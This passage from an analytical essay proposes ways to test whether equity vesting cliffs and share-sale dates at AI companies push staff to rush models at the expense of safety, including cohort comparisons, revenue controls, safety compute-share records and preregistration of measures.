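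OpenAI's changes to its cliff allow a separate test of Laux's argument. If each change covered only new recruits, researchers could compare people who joined shortly before and after it. If Laux is right, those without a cliff should take on longer projects in their first year. Better AI tools may be shortening everyone's projects, so researchers would also need to compare new recruits with established staff. If new recruits' projects did not lengthen relative to those of established staff, that would count against the idea that the cliff had been encouraging quick results.

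Ordinary commercial pressure complicates all these tests. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to less than 50% shortly before it listed. A company whose growth is slowing like this might rush a model regardless of what its staff planned to do with their shares. Comparing staff dates with investor dates a few weeks apart would partly control for this pressure, because revenue growth is unlikely to change much in that time.

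A weekly record of the share of computing that safety teams receive would be far more useful than any of these outside measures. Anthropic has published the figure for one week in July 2026. A series from before the listing until the summer of 2027 would cover the staff and co-founder releases. The theory predicts that safety's share of computing would fall before the releases and perhaps recover afterwards. If it held steady or rose, that would be evidence against the theory, provided the company did not change what it counted as safety.

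Researchers should choose their measures and publish their predictions before the co-founders' release in May 2027. There are so few sale dates and so many possible measures of safety that someone who chose a measure afterwards could almost always find one that had fallen.
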